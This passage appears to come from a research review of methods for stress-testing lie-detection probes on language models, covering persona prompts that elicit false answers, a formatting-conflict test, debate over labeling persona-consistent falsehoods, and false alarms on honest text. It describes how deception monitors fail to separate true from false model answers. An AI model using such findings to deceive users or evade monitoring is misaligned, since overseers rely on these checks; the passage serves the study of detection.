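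von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, held the persona fixed. They placed true and false answers under the same prompt, such as one telling the model to be a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight published probes they tested could not separate the two reliably. In another test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "[11]" and "(13)". Two further tests set truth against the likelihood of the answer and against a persona's private belief. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

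They label a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the persona, because users receive the same false information either way. Smith and colleagues would regard this labeling choice as open. Someone who thinks the persona changes the model's belief would label the same answers honest and want a detector to give them low scores.

A simpler check is to run the detector on honest text that resembles deception, where every alarm is false. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built several sets of such text in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, and two published deception probes often raised alarms on them. Because this check uses only the honest half of the design, it doesn't measure how often a detector misses deception.
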